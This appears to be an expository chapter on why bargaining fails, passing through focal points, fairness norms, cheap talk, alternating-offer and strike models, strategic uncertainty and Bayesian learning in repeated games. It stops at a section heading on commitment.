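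Besides selfishness, modesty can cause coordination to fail when both players give way. Isoni and Sugden (2025), in *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games*, found that players claimed near discs more often than far ones, as team reasoning predicts, but that players favoured by this cue sometimes declined the advantage.

Cues that single out a player may work better than cues that single out a strategy. The survey reports a 1993 experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues on a Battle of the Sexes with payoffs of 600 and 200. Players reached the row player's favourite equilibrium 19 per cent of the time, but 62 per cent of the time when the row player chose first. The column player still could not see that choice, so moving first made the row player stand out without giving her a strategic advantage.

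### Two fair divisions

An even split is the obvious focal point when people divide money, but its popularity is hard to interpret because people may also like equality. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Average offers are often 40 to 50 per cent, and responders often reject offers below 20 per cent. Responders have no coordination problem left to solve when they decide, so focal reasoning alone cannot explain these rejections.

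A situation can also suggest two fair divisions. In 1992, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden ran a demand game in which two players pooled their cards to make a set of four aces worth £10, then each demanded a share. When each had contributed two aces, 95 per cent of players demanded £5. When one had contributed three, dividing the money in proportion to the aces would give £7.50 and £2.50, while dividing it equally would still give £5 each. Of the players with one ace, 48 per cent demanded £5 and 33 per cent demanded £2.50. Of those with three, 52 per cent demanded £5, 24 per cent £6 and 12 per cent £7.50.

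Given these figures, at least 17 per cent of randomly formed pairs would fail, because the player with three aces would demand £6 or £7.50 and the other would demand £5. In another 17 per cent, the player with three aces would ask for £5 and the other for £2.50, leaving a quarter of the money unclaimed. The players who asked for £6 were probably trying to compromise between the two principles, but £6 also fails against a demand for £5.

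Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, studied a similar conflict in negotiations where players could exchange messages and proposals. Two players divided 100 lottery tickets before a deadline, and each ticket gave its owner a 1 per cent chance of winning that player's own prize, which was $20 for one player and $5 for the other. An even split gives both players the same chance of winning. Giving 20 tickets to the player with the $20 prize and 80 to the other gives both the same expected earnings of $4.

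Each player either wins her prize or does not, so her chance of winning measures her payoff whatever the prize is worth. Players therefore had complete information about the payoffs even if they did not know each other's prizes, and Nash's bargaining solution is a 50-50 split in every case. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) reports that the agreements depended mainly on whether the player with the $5 prize knew both prizes. Agreements were close to 50-50 when she did not, and moved towards equal expected earnings when she did.

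What players knew also affected how often they failed to agree. Lecture slides titled *Nash Bargaining* give these failure rates:

| Who knew both prizes | Who knew what was common knowledge | It was not |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 17% | 26% |

Negotiations failed least often when neither player knew the other's prize. In that case, only an even split of the tickets looked fair. A $5 player who knew both prizes could argue for 80 tickets, but the $20 player had less reason to expect this argument if he did not know that she knew them. Even when both players knew both prizes and this was common knowledge, one negotiation in six failed.

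An earlier experiment expressed the prizes in chips, which each player could exchange for money at a personal rate. When players knew how many chips the other could win, but not what those chips were worth, their agreements stayed near 50-50. They could have argued for equal expected chips just as they could for equal expected dollars, but they did not see equal expected chips as fair.

Roth and Schoumaker then changed players' expectations without changing the game. In each of 25 games, a player with a $40 prize and one with a $10 prize bargained over how to divide lottery tickets. Both stated demands and, if these were incompatible, each could either repeat their demand or accept the other's offer. For the first 15 games, two of the three groups unknowingly played against a computer. It steered one group towards giving the $40 player 20 per cent of the tickets and the other towards an even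 split. In the last ten games, everyone played against people from their own group and could see part of each opponent's record.

When they reached agreement, the $40 players received on average 27 per cent of the tickets in the group steered towards 20 per cent, 50 per cent in the group steered towards an even split, and 43 per cent in the group that had never played the computer. The groups' divisions did not converge over the ten games, because players expected a particular division and met opponents who expected the same one. The steered groups each failed to agree in nine of 50 games and the third group in 15, though this difference could be due to chance.

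### What fully informed players can use

The two steered groups had the same rules and payoffs, so a newcomer could not have worked out from the game alone that one division was normal in one group and a different division in the other. He would have needed to know the groups' history. The same is true of drivers. Sugden notes that some places give priority at a crossroads to the more important road and others to the driver coming from the right. If a driver on the main road follows the first custom and a driver coming from his right follows the second, neither gives way.

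Better reasoning may help players find a cue they already share. In a 2019 experiment by Stefania Sitzia and Jiwei Zheng, pairs of people playing as a single player chose the focal strategy more often than individuals did. But players from different backgrounds can respond differently to the same cue. Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing found in 2014 that Indian participants followed a label more often than Americans did when it drew attention to an unequal division, while Americans responded more strongly when it drew attention to an equal one.

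Players who share every cue could still fail to agree. Suppose Ann did 60 per cent of the work that earned the 100, while Bob received 60 the last time they divided a sum. Ann would get 60 if they divided the money by contribution, but only 40 if they followed precedent. Both players know both facts and understand why the other might appeal to either, but they do not know which principle the other will follow. If each follows the one that favours them, both demand 60.

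## Talking first, and bargaining over time

Ann and Bob both demanded 60 because neither knew which principle the other would follow. If they could talk before choosing, or answer each other's offers, that might seem enough to avoid a failed deal.

### Messages that cost nothing

Economists call a message cheap talk if it binds nobody, cannot be verified and does not directly change anyone's payoff. Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk* that such a message can still affect payoffs indirectly, because people respond to it.

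Rational players need not respond to what others say. Every game with cheap talk has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which Bob ignores everything Ann says, so she has no reason to say anything informative, and he therefore has no reason to listen. Farrell and Rabin find this equilibrium absurd for people who share a language. They assume that a listener starts from the literal meaning of a message and then asks whether the speaker had a reason to lie.

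They use two tests of credibility. A message is self-committing if the speaker will want to do what she said once the listener believes her. It is self-signaling if she wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. In one example, Susan and Roberto are leaving work in separate cars and want to eat together at any of three equally good restaurants. Susan says she is going to the second one, and her message passes both tests. If Roberto believes her, he will go there, so she will want to go there too, and she has nothing to gain by sending him to the wrong place. Her message solves the problem, and may do so better than a focal point would. If the obvious meeting place is a poor restaurant at the railway station, people who cannot talk may end up eating there.

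The Stag Hunt is a harder case. In Aumann's version, a hunter who has decided to hunt hare still does slightly better if the other hunts stag, so she will say "I'm hunting stag" whatever she intends. The message is self-committing but not self-signaling, and Aumann concluded that it should have no effect. Farrell and Rabin took this argument seriously but suspected that talk would help anyway.

*When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, by Ellingsen and Östling, reviews experiments that give some support to both sides. Kenneth Clark and colleagues let both players send messages in two Stag Hunts. In one, hare paid the same whatever the other player did, so a hare hunter had nothing to gain from lying. Talk raised coordination on stag in that game from 2 to 70 per cent. In a more standard version, where a hare hunter could gain by lying, coordination on stag was only 19 per cent even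 with talk. But Gary Charness found 86 per cent coordination on stag across three versions of the game when one player sent a message. Crawford (2019), in *Experiments on Cognition, Communication, Coordination, and Cooperation in Relationships*, judges that theory still does not fully explain why communication matters as much as it does.

In the 40/50/60 game, Ann can credibly announce that she will demand 60. If Bob believes her, he will demand 40, and she will then want to demand 60. She also has no reason to make the announcement falsely, since a player who intends to demand 40 gets 40 whatever the other believes. But Bob can just as credibly announce that he will demand 60. Either announcement alone would settle how they divide the money, but if both players make it, the division remains unsettled. Farrell and Rabin compare such exchanges to two pedestrians who keep stepping the same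 way to let each other pass.

### How much more talk helps

Players whose announcements clash can try again. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, asked how much this helps them coordinate in games like the Battle of the Sexes. He studied several firms deciding whether to enter an industry with room for only one, and noted that the analysis also applies to bargaining under complete information.

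Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, sets out the assumptions. In each round, both players simultaneously announce what they intend to do. They carry out the first pair of announcements that forms an equilibrium and ignore any others. If no such pair comes up before the talk ends, they play the equilibrium in which both randomise. Since nothing distinguishes their positions, they also randomise their announcements in the same way.

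Take the couple in the Battle of the Sexes, who each expect 2/3 without talk. Suppose they have one round of talk, and each insists on their own favourite with probability *q*. If the other insists, giving way earns 1 and insisting leads back to 2/3. If the other gives way, insisting earns 2 and giving way leads back to 2/3. Both announcements must be equally good for a player to randomise, so

(2/3)*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = *q* + (2/3)(1 − *q*),

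which gives *q* = 0.8 and an expected payoff of 0.93. Replacing 2/3 with 0.93 gives the result for two rounds, and so on.

| Rounds of talk | Chance that each insists in the first round | Chance of an evening together | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44% | 0.67 |
| One | 80% | 62% | 0.93 |
| Two | 94% | 66% | 0.996 |
| Unlimited | Approaches 100% | Approaches 67% | Approaches 1 |

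Extra rounds of talk give each player more chances to give way later, and so less reason to give way now. The couple still spend a third of their evenings apart however long they talk, and neither averages a higher payoff than they would get by always going to the other's favourite. Farrell showed that talk cannot achieve complete coordination in this kind of equilibrium if the players' interests conflict even slightly.

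The couple could do better with a scheme Farrell and Rabin mention, in which each player says "odd" or "even" at the same time. If the words match, they go to her favourite, and if not, they go to his. When both choose their words at random, neither can influence the result, and they spend every evening together with an average payoff of 1.5. But they would first have to agree to use this scheme, and a partner who is insisting on the concert may ignore the proposal like any other announcement. Farrell and Rabin doubt that such fair equilibria would emerge from ordinary talk, and expect each player to argue for their own favourite.

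Rabin (1994), in *A Model of Pre-Game Communication*, gives a more general guarantee. If players talk for long enough and their strategies, including what they say, form an equilibrium, each player gets at least her payoff in the efficient Nash equilibrium that is worst for her, because she can always give up and tell the other player to choose. In the Battle of the Sexes, this guarantees each player a payoff of 1, more than the 2/3 she expects without talk.

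The guarantee is much less useful in the demand game. In the 40/50/60 version, the worst efficient equilibrium gives a player 40, which she could get without talking by demanding 40. In the full game, the guaranteed payoff is close to zero because some efficient equilibria leave a player with almost nothing.

The guarantee also depends on the players being in equilibrium. Rabin rejected the strong form of the hypothesis that communication leads to a Nash equilibrium, and developed another concept, negotiated rationalizability, for players who maximise their expected payoffs but may predict each other wrongly. For example, each partner might insist on their own favourite throughout the conversation, confident that the other will give way in the last round. Each expects 2, which is more than the guarantee, so they turn down the 1 they would get by giving way. They spend the evening apart and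 get nothing. Both are rational, and either could have protected themselves by saying "you choose", but neither thought it necessary.

### One speaker or two

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989), in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, compared different ways of talking in the laboratory. Players could state which action they planned to take or say nothing. Ellingsen and Östling give the resulting rates of coordination:

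| Communication | Players reaching an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| One player sends a message | 95% |
| Both send a message, once | 55% |

Letting the second player speak removed most of the benefit. Three rounds of two-way messages worked better than one, as Farrell's model predicts. Silence was a problem as well as clashing announcements, since 27 per cent of the players in the two-way game sent no message, compared with 5 per cent in the one-way game.

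In *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information*, Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues (2025) found a similar advantage for one-way talk when players also had private information. About 80 per cent of players were truthful whether one or both could speak, but they earned more when only one could.

One-way talk works because the rules specify whose announcement counts. When both negotiators can speak, there is no such rule, and each would prefer to make the announcement while the other listens. More freedom to talk doesn't necessarily solve this. Players in Roth and Murnighan's experiments could exchange messages, and some pairs still failed to agree.

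### Alternating offers

Ariel Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982) replaced free talk with a fixed order of offers and a penalty for delay. This change seems to remove the selection problem.

The reasoning is easiest to see in a version with a deadline. Ann and Bob have three days to divide 100. Ann proposes a division on Monday. If Bob refuses, he proposes one on Tuesday, and if Ann refuses that, she makes a final proposal on Wednesday. The money loses a tenth of its value to them each day they wait, and if they never agree, they get nothing.

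They can reason backwards. On Wednesday, Ann can demand all 100, since Bob gets nothing by refusing. On Tuesday, getting 100 a day later is worth 90 to her, so Bob must offer her 90 and can keep 10. On Monday, getting 10 a day later is worth 9 to Bob, so Ann offers him 9 and keeps 91. He accepts, so they lose nothing to delay.

Rubinstein's game has no deadline, so it can't be solved by reasoning backward from the last day. He used a stronger form of equilibrium called subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the strategies form an equilibrium after every possible sequence of moves, not just from the start. This excludes threats that a player would not want to carry out. An argument like the repeated deletions used earlier then narrows down what the proposer can get.

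1. A proposer can never get more than 100, so whoever receives an offer can hope for at most 100 tomorrow, worth 90 today. He accepts anything above 90, and the proposer is sure of at least 10.
2. Someone who refuses an offer becomes tomorrow's proposer, and so is sure of at least 10 then, worth 9 today. He refuses anything below 9, so today's proposer gets at most 91.
3. If a proposer gets at most 91, waiting is worth at most 81.9 to the other player, so the proposer is sure of at least 18.1. That in turn lowers the most a proposer can get to 83.7.

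The range narrows to 52.6 for the proposer and 47.4 for the other player. They agree on the first day because delay would shrink the sum, leaving the proposer less after offering the other player enough to accept. If delay shrinks the sum very little, the division is almost even.

The order of moves therefore selects one division from infinitely many, which the payoffs of the demand game could not do. But this works only if the players can count on subgame-perfect play after every offer, including offers that neither expected. They must also know where they are in the game. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025) studies a proposer who faces an absentminded respondent. The respondent may refuse even in the final period because he does not realise that the deadline has come, and the game then has more than one equilibrium.

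### Strikes and wars without secrets

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 12 Bargaining* gives strikes, lawsuits and wars as examples of costly delay, which the simplest models with complete information do not produce. Raquel Fernandez and Jacob Glazer showed in *Striking for a Bargain Between Two Completely Informed Agents* (1991) that a small change to Rubinstein's game is enough to produce such delay.

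In their model, a union and a firm take turns proposing a new wage while an old contract remains in force. In any week without agreement, the union can work at the old wage or strike, and if it strikes, both sides get nothing that week. Suppose the firm's weekly output is worth 100, the old weekly wage bill is 40, and each side discounts the future by 1 per cent a week.

In one subgame-perfect equilibrium, the union never strikes, because the firm would not raise its offer afterwards, and the wage bill stays at 40. In another equilibrium, the union strikes whenever the firm refuses its proposal but keeps working when it refuses the firm's proposal. The firm then loses a week's profit by refusing, while the union still gets the old wage if it refuses, so the two sides settle at once on about 70. The threat to strike is credible because both sides expect the wage bill to stay at 40 if the union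 fails to carry it out.

These two equilibria can support a third, in which the union strikes for ten weeks and then both sides agree on 55 for the union and 45 for the firm. Allowing for the delay, this is worth about as much as an immediate 49.7 a week to the union and 40.7 to the firm. Both would do better by agreeing on the same split at the start, but each would do worse by trying to end the strike early. If the union proposes an early settlement or goes back to work, play switches to the equilibrium that gives the union 40. If the firm makes a serious early offer, play switches to the one that leaves the firm with about 30.

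Branislav Slantchev applied similar reasoning to war in *The Power to Hurt* (2003). He assumed that fighting does harm and brings no benefits, and that peace is also an equilibrium. Even so, two fully informed states may fight before they settle, although both would prefer other agreements to the one they finally reach. His explanation depends on each state's ability to harm the other and to endure harm itself. Fearon's explanation from private information does not apply, since neither state has any.

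The union and the firm predict each other correctly throughout the strike, so they are in a wasteful equilibrium rather than miscoordinating. The weak point of this explanation is its reliance on a convention that punishes whoever suggests a better deal. Two rational parties could surely notice that the suggestion would help them both, and might expect each other to welcome it. The equilibrium shows that they can be trapped if they expect the suggestion to be punished, but it doesn't explain why they would expect that.

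### Optimism

Two sides may delay agreement because both expect to do well by waiting. *Bargaining Without Common Prior* describes a model by William Landes and Richard Posner in which a plaintiff and a defendant can settle or go to trial. Suppose the plaintiff expects an award of 80, the defendant expects to pay 30, and a trial would cost each of them 10. The plaintiff will not settle for less than 70, and the defendant will not pay more than 40, so they go to court.

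The economist Muhamet Yildiz shows that this explanation does not carry over easily to longer negotiations. In his model, the players are optimistic about how often they will get to make offers. If both remain optimistic enough for long enough, they agree immediately in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. An optimistic opponent will refuse a poor offer tomorrow, so each player gains less by waiting for the chance to make an offer.

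### Why a bargainer withholds a good offer

Friedenberg (2019), in *Bargaining Under Strategic Uncertainty*, finds a different source of delay, which she calls second-order optimism. A bargainer holds back a good offer because she fears it would make the other side more optimistic about what it can get later. The bargainer need not be optimistic herself.

Friedenberg allows no uncertainty about payoffs or available actions, and she restricts uncertainty about the other player in two ways. The first is on-path strategic certainty, which means that each player is certain what the other will do as long as the negotiation goes as expected, and uncertainty arises only after a surprise move. This rules out the simplest explanation of failure, that the players began with incompatible expectations.

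Her other assumption is a strong rationality condition that Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi introduced in 2002. Each player maximises her expected payoff at every point she could reach, given what she believes there. She also keeps believing that the other player is rational as long as his moves are consistent with that, even if they surprise her. She believes just as persistently that he holds this belief about her, and so on without end. So a player cannot dismiss a surprising move as a mistake if a rational, sophisticated opponent could have made it.

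Ann and Bob's three-day negotiation shows how delay can occur even under these assumptions. Suppose both expect Ann to demand all 100 on Monday, Bob to refuse, and the two to agree on Tuesday that she gets 90 and he gets 10. That deal is worth 81 to her and 9 to him in Monday's money. Both would be better off if she demanded 90 on Monday and he accepted. She might still not make that offer, for the following reasons.

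1. Bob expects a demand of 100, so a demand of 90 would surprise him.
2. She fears that he would explain it by supposing that she doubts his rationality, and thinks he would refuse to take less than 20 even on Wednesday.
3. An Ann with that doubt would expect to get only 80 on Wednesday, worth 72 on Tuesday. She would therefore accept 75 on Tuesday and let Bob have 25.
4. A payment of 25 on Tuesday is worth 22.5 to Bob on Monday. He would refuse the 10 she had offered and wait.

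Bob would be wrong to expect her to accept his demand for 25. She would refuse and take everything on Wednesday, which is worth 81 to her on Monday. But that is no more than she gets by demanding 100 at the start. To win his agreement on Monday, she would have to leave him 22.5 and keep only 77.5. So no Monday offer improves on the delay she already expects, and because she never offers him 22.5, she never learns how he would respond.

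Unlike the strike equilibrium, this also needs no separate convention for punishing a player who suggests a better deal. That player suffers because of what the other side infers from the suggestion.

Friedenberg thinks such explanations matter most for parties who know each other well. In the *Supplement to "Bargaining Under Strategic Uncertainty"*, she points out that unions and firms, or neighbouring states, often negotiate repeatedly and can learn each other's preferences. Some theories attribute delay to uncertainty about whether the other side can make concessions. A party that has already seen the other concede can have that doubt only if it thinks the other has since lost the ability.

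### What a wider range of beliefs changes

Bob's optimism depends on which beliefs he thinks Ann might have. Under the strong rationality condition, he must assume that she is as sophisticated as her demand of 90 allows. He can conclude that she doubts his rationality only if every more sophisticated Ann he considers possible would have made a different demand.

Friedenberg therefore examines the three-period game with a much richer set of possible beliefs, which includes every way a player could be certain, at each point, of the other's strategy and beliefs. With the numbers used here, the players then reason as follows.

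| Step | What it implies for Ann | What it implies for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She refuses on Tuesday only if what she would demand on Wednesday makes up for the wait | He accepts any Wednesday offer that leaves him something, and any Monday demand below 10 |
| 2 | She demands 100 on Wednesday, and accepts on Tuesday only if Bob keeps 10 or less | He accepts on Monday only if Ann demands 91 or less |
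| 3 | Her Monday demand can still be anything from 10 to 100 | He demands exactly 10 on Tuesday, and refuses on Monday only if Ann demands 91 or more |
| 4 | She demands 91 on Monday | No further change |

The third step removes Bob's optimism. Some of the beliefs he now considers possible would lead an Ann who knows he is rational to demand 90 on Monday. If she makes that demand, he must therefore conclude that she will hold out for 90 on Tuesday as well. Refusing can bring him at most 10 on Tuesday, worth 9 on Monday, so he accepts the 10 she offers. Once Ann knows this, she demands 91, he accepts, and they reach the standard agreement without delay.

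Friedenberg does not know whether a set of beliefs this rich exists, or whether any players within it could satisfy the strong rationality condition at every level. She maintains that even if none could, delay in the three-period game depends partly on some beliefs being missing from the set the players consider possible.

Open-minded reasoners might not delay, at least in a negotiation this short. But the strong rationality condition governs only how players choose among the explanations they consider possible, and does not require them to consider every explanation. Two negotiators from the same industry might both assume that only a frightened opponent opens with a generous offer. Both would then wait until Tuesday, and neither would be making an error of logic.

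## Whether players can learn to predict each other

Sugden objected that common knowledge of rationality gives a player nothing like a weather record on which to base a forecast. Players who meet every day can build a record of each other's choices. If they use it well, they might come to expect the same equilibrium even though they began with incompatible expectations.

### A grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who repeat the same game forever. A strategy in a repeated game specifies a player's action, or the odds with which she randomises, after every possible history. Each player starts with probabilities for the other's possible strategies, updates them by Bayes' rule, and plays a best response to them. She knows her own payoffs but need not know the other's, and the two need not have a common prior.

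Kalai and Lehrer proved that if each player starts by giving positive probability to the plan the other is actually following, a condition called a grain of truth, both will eventually predict the course of play accurately. Because they also play best responses, their play then comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

A short calculation shows why a grain of truth is enough for Ann to learn to predict Bob. Suppose Bob's plan doesn't involve randomising, and Ann initially gives it a probability of 1/100. Each time Bob acts, Bayes' rule divides the probability of his true plan by the probability she had given to that action. The true plan's probability therefore never falls, and it more than doubles whenever he does something she thought less than 50 per cent likely. Since a probability can't exceed 1, this can happen at most six times, however long the game lasts. If she had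 started at one in a million, the limit would be 19.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example in which the condition holds. Two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each believes that the other will cooperate until some date, which may never come, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any such belief is a plan of the same kind: cooperate until the other seems likely enough to defect soon, and then defect. Each player's actual plan is therefore one that the other considered possible, and eventually they either both cooperate forever or both defect forever. But this set of plans is very small, and if the players also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the other's last move, their best responses may no longer be among the plans they consider.

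### Broad beliefs and best responses

A player cannot guarantee the condition by trying to allow for every plan her opponent might follow. For any forecasting method, some opponent does the opposite, going left whenever the method gives "left" a probability of 50 per cent or less and right otherwise. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, concludes that no belief allows a player to learn to predict every possible opponent. Ann has to leave some plans out, so she needs a reason to think that Bob's is not one of them.

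Nachbar asks whether caution could provide one. He supposes that players have in mind a set of conventional plans, such as all those a finite computer program could carry out. The set must not favour any equilibrium in advance, so it cannot depend on the payoffs and must treat the players and their actions alike. If it contains a plan, it must also contain trivial variants, such as the same plan with two actions swapped. Ideally, each player could learn to predict any conventional plan and would have a best response that was also conventional.

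Nachbar proves that no beliefs achieve both if the players are impatient enough and neither has a weakly dominant action, one that is at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does. In some games, including the Battle of the Sexes, the result holds however patient the players are. He assumes complete information, so his theorem applies to fully informed players. The 40/50/60 game has no weakly dominant demand, so the theorem applies to it if its players are impatient enough.

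To see how the conflict arises, suppose Ann thinks Bob demands either 40 or 60 at random each day, with fixed odds she does not know. She starts with her usual estimate of 0.7 for the probability that he demands 40, weights it as heavily as five observed meetings, and adds each new demand to the count. Her best response is to demand 60 when her estimate is above two thirds and 40 when it is below. Bob thinks about her in the same way.

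| Day | Each player's estimate that the other will demand 40 | Both demand | Each gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 60 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 60 | 0 |

The pattern then repeats forever. Deals fail one day in three, while rational players with a common prior would fail to agree at most one day in five. Each player averages 26.7 a day but would have averaged 40 by demanding 40 every day. Their estimates converge on the correct frequency, with each player demanding 40 on two days out of three. They miss the cycle because neither considered that the other's demands might follow one. Economists call this way of learning fictitious play, and Nachbar remarks that it can produce cycles that an outside analyst would spot at once.

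Each player believes that the other ignores the past, but the best response to that belief depends on the past, so each follows a plan that the other had ruled out. If Ann also allowed for cycles, her best response would be a plan for detecting and exploiting them, and Bob would have to allow for that plan. Nachbar shows that widening the set of plans each player considers possible does not help as long as the set stays neutral between equilibria. Each addition makes the best responses more complicated, and a set large enough to contain them is too large for the players to learn. His result does not rule out successful learning, but it shows that allowing for more plans in this neutral way cannot guarantee it.

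Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that Nachbar's requirement is too strong. Players need to be able to learn only the courses of play that best responses would produce, not every course that conventional plans could produce. For example, a couple who had learned that they were going to opposite events every night would stop, so their beliefs can ignore that possibility. Under this weaker requirement, Norman shows that Bayesian players can learn an equilibrium in many coordination games, while the obstacle remains in games such as matching pennies, where equilibrium requires randomising. In one of his examples, each player knows that the other's plan depends on only a limited number of recent rounds. They randomise until they happen to match, and then keep matching. Norman's argument seems right, and it weakens the case for pessimism about bargaining,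 but it shows only that suitable beliefs exist, not that two rational strangers would hold them.

### Matching pennies with private tastes

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reach a stronger conclusion for a different kind of game. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player A wins if the coins match, and player B wins if they don't. If the prize is a dollar, the only equilibrium is for both to choose heads or tails with equal probability. Foster and Young see no difficulty with prediction in this case, since the players know the equilibrium and can predict each other's odds.

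They then replace the dollar with prizes that depend on how the coins fall.

| | B: heads | B: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **A: heads** | B buys A an ice cream cone | A buys B a coke |
| **A: tails** | A buys B a bag of chips | B buys A a milk shake |

Neither player knows how much the other values these things. They play once a day, and we assume for simplicity that each cares only about that day's result. Over the first ten days, B has alternated between tails and heads, ending on heads.

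1. A expects tails next, so he will certainly play tails.
2. If B is good at predicting him, she knows this and plays heads, which makes his prediction wrong.
3. The same trouble arises whenever both are certain to play a particular side, because one wants to match and the other does not. For both to predict well, at least one must be about to randomise.
4. A rational player randomises only if heads and tails are exactly as good as each other. If B thinks A will play heads with probability 0.127, her feelings about the four prizes must balance exactly at that figure.
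5. Ten days of play can lead her to only finitely many different predictions, while her tastes could have taken any value in a continuous range. The probability that they balance is therefore zero.

The same argument applies on every later day, so someone is always predicting badly. Foster and Young's theorem extends this to players who care about the future, and holds for any learning rule.

Foster and Young's theorem covers only two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium gives every action some probability. Each payoff changes by a small random amount, drawn once from a continuous range, which only the player who receives that payoff observes. Players learn only from each other's actions. For almost all such payoffs, it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other and that play never settles near an equilibrium. Foster and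 Young extend the theorem to some larger games, but only ones whose equilibria also require randomising. Their corollary covers every finite game, but it assumes that the random changes follow a normal distribution, so they can be large enough to turn any game into one like matching pennies. They conclude only that learning has some chance of failing.

The theorem does not cover Ann and Bob, because they know each other's payoffs and because the 40/50/60 game has equilibria in which nobody randomises, so neither has to be exactly indifferent between two demands. They face the difficulty Nachbar describes, which is reaching compatible expectations from beliefs that did not already favour one equilibrium.

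### Agents that can hold true beliefs about each other

Leike and colleagues looked for a large set of plans that contains the best responses to beliefs about those plans. If Ann's program predicts Bob's by running it, and his predicts hers the same way, neither ever finishes. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) avoids this loop with an oracle, an imaginary device that programs can consult. A program can ask whether another program, which may itself consult the oracle, will produce a certain output with a probability above some number. The oracle answers correctly if the true probability is above or below that number, and may answer at random if they are equal.

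The random answers prevent paradoxes. Consider a program that asks whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. A definite yes or no would be false. If the oracle instead answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 and 0 equally often, and the oracle stays within its rules.

Leike and colleagues consider the set of all plans that a program can carry out with such an oracle. The set includes every plan an ordinary computer could carry out, as well as best responses to beliefs that give every plan in the set some probability. Ann and Bob can therefore both hold such beliefs and still follow plans that the other considered possible.

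Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, give a full proof for the case that Kalai and Lehrer studied, in which the players know the repeated game. The 2016 paper had said that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem would apply, but did not prove it completely. Wyeth and colleagues also explain why the earlier impossibility results do not rule out theirs. Nachbar's result requires that for every randomising plan in the set, the set also contains a deterministic plan that uses only actions the randomising plan might take. Some of the oracle plans have no such counterpart. Foster and Young's argument requires payoffs that can vary by arbitrary real numbers, which this framework does not allow.

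A grain of truth is not enough to bring agents to equilibrium if they do not know what game they are in. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two agents are playing matching pennies without knowing it. One repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always plays heads. The second loses two rounds out of three and could easily do better, but each agent believes that changing its routine would very probably bring it a payoff of zero forever, so neither ever tests this belief. Agents who use Thompson sampling pick one hypothesis at random according to its current probability, act on it for a while, and then pick again, so they sometimes try things that they think are probably a mistake. Both papers show that these agents do approach equilibrium.

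No computer could run any of these agents exactly, because they give weight to infinitely many programs and plan over an unlimited future. One version of the oracle is limit computable, which means that a program could produce a series of guesses that settle on its answers, but no one could ever tell how close the current guess was. All the agents must also consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify, although they speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture.

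That assumption hides a selection problem. Suppose Ann's and Bob's programs each ask the oracle what the other will demand and then play a best response. An oracle that predicts 60 for Ann and 40 for Bob is correct, because its answers lead them to make those demands. Oracles that predict 40 and 60, or 50 each, would be equally correct. If Ann and Bob consult different oracles, each may be told that the other will demand 40, and both will then demand 60. A shared oracle gives them compatible expectations because its answers already select one equilibrium.

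### Single meetings and long relationships

Learning is least useful to players who meet once for high stakes. A player may be able to tolerate six bad surprises over a lifetime of small deals, but even one may be too many if it starts a war. The theorem also does not extend to every long relationship. Sandroni and Werlang show in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'* that Kalai and Lehrer's condition does not ensure play close to equilibrium when the game has a long but finite horizon.

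Experience of smaller disputes may not teach players to predict each other in larger ones. Leike and colleagues point out that agents who start without knowing their environment generally do not learn what would happen in situations that never arise. Two states that have settled fishing disputes for decades can predict each other well in those disputes, but their record is compatible with many different plans for a crisis over territory. Provoking a crisis to find out which plans they hold would be dangerous.

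Players who meet often may learn to predict each other perfectly, but this does not determine which equilibrium they learn. If Ann and Bob play the 40/50/60 game every day, there is an equilibrium in which Ann always gets 60, another in which Bob does, and another in which they take turns. In a fourth, they each roll dice every day and deals fail one time in nine, so accurate prediction does not even guarantee agreement. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, whether the players end up cooperating or defecting depends on their starting beliefs. Roth and Schoumaker's two steered groups learned to expect different divisions because they had different histories. The equilibrium players reach therefore depends on their histories and starting beliefs, which an AI system's developers may partly choose.

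The prospect of learning can also make players hold out longer. If Ann believes that Bob will adapt to her, she has a reason to insist on 60 until he does. She would lose 200 over five failed days compared with demanding 40, but an extra 20 a day would make up for that in ten days. Bob can make the same calculation. Each may correctly predict that the other will insist today and still expect the other to give way next week. Kalai and Lehrer show that such expectations eventually become accurate if they contain a grain of truth, but Ann and Bob do not recover what they lose in the meantime.

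## Commitments, readable source code and agreed fallbacks

If Ann expects Bob to adapt to her, she has a reason to insist on 60 until he does. If she could make herself unable to accept less, she would not have to wait, because Bob's best response would be to demand 40. But Bob can try to commit himself in the same way.

Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, describes Schelling's view that much of bargaining consists of each side trying to convince the other that it cannot retreat from a favourable position. One of Schelling's examples is a union official who may lose his job if he gives way. This threat weakens him in one sense, but it helps him hold out for more.

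### When both attempts succeed

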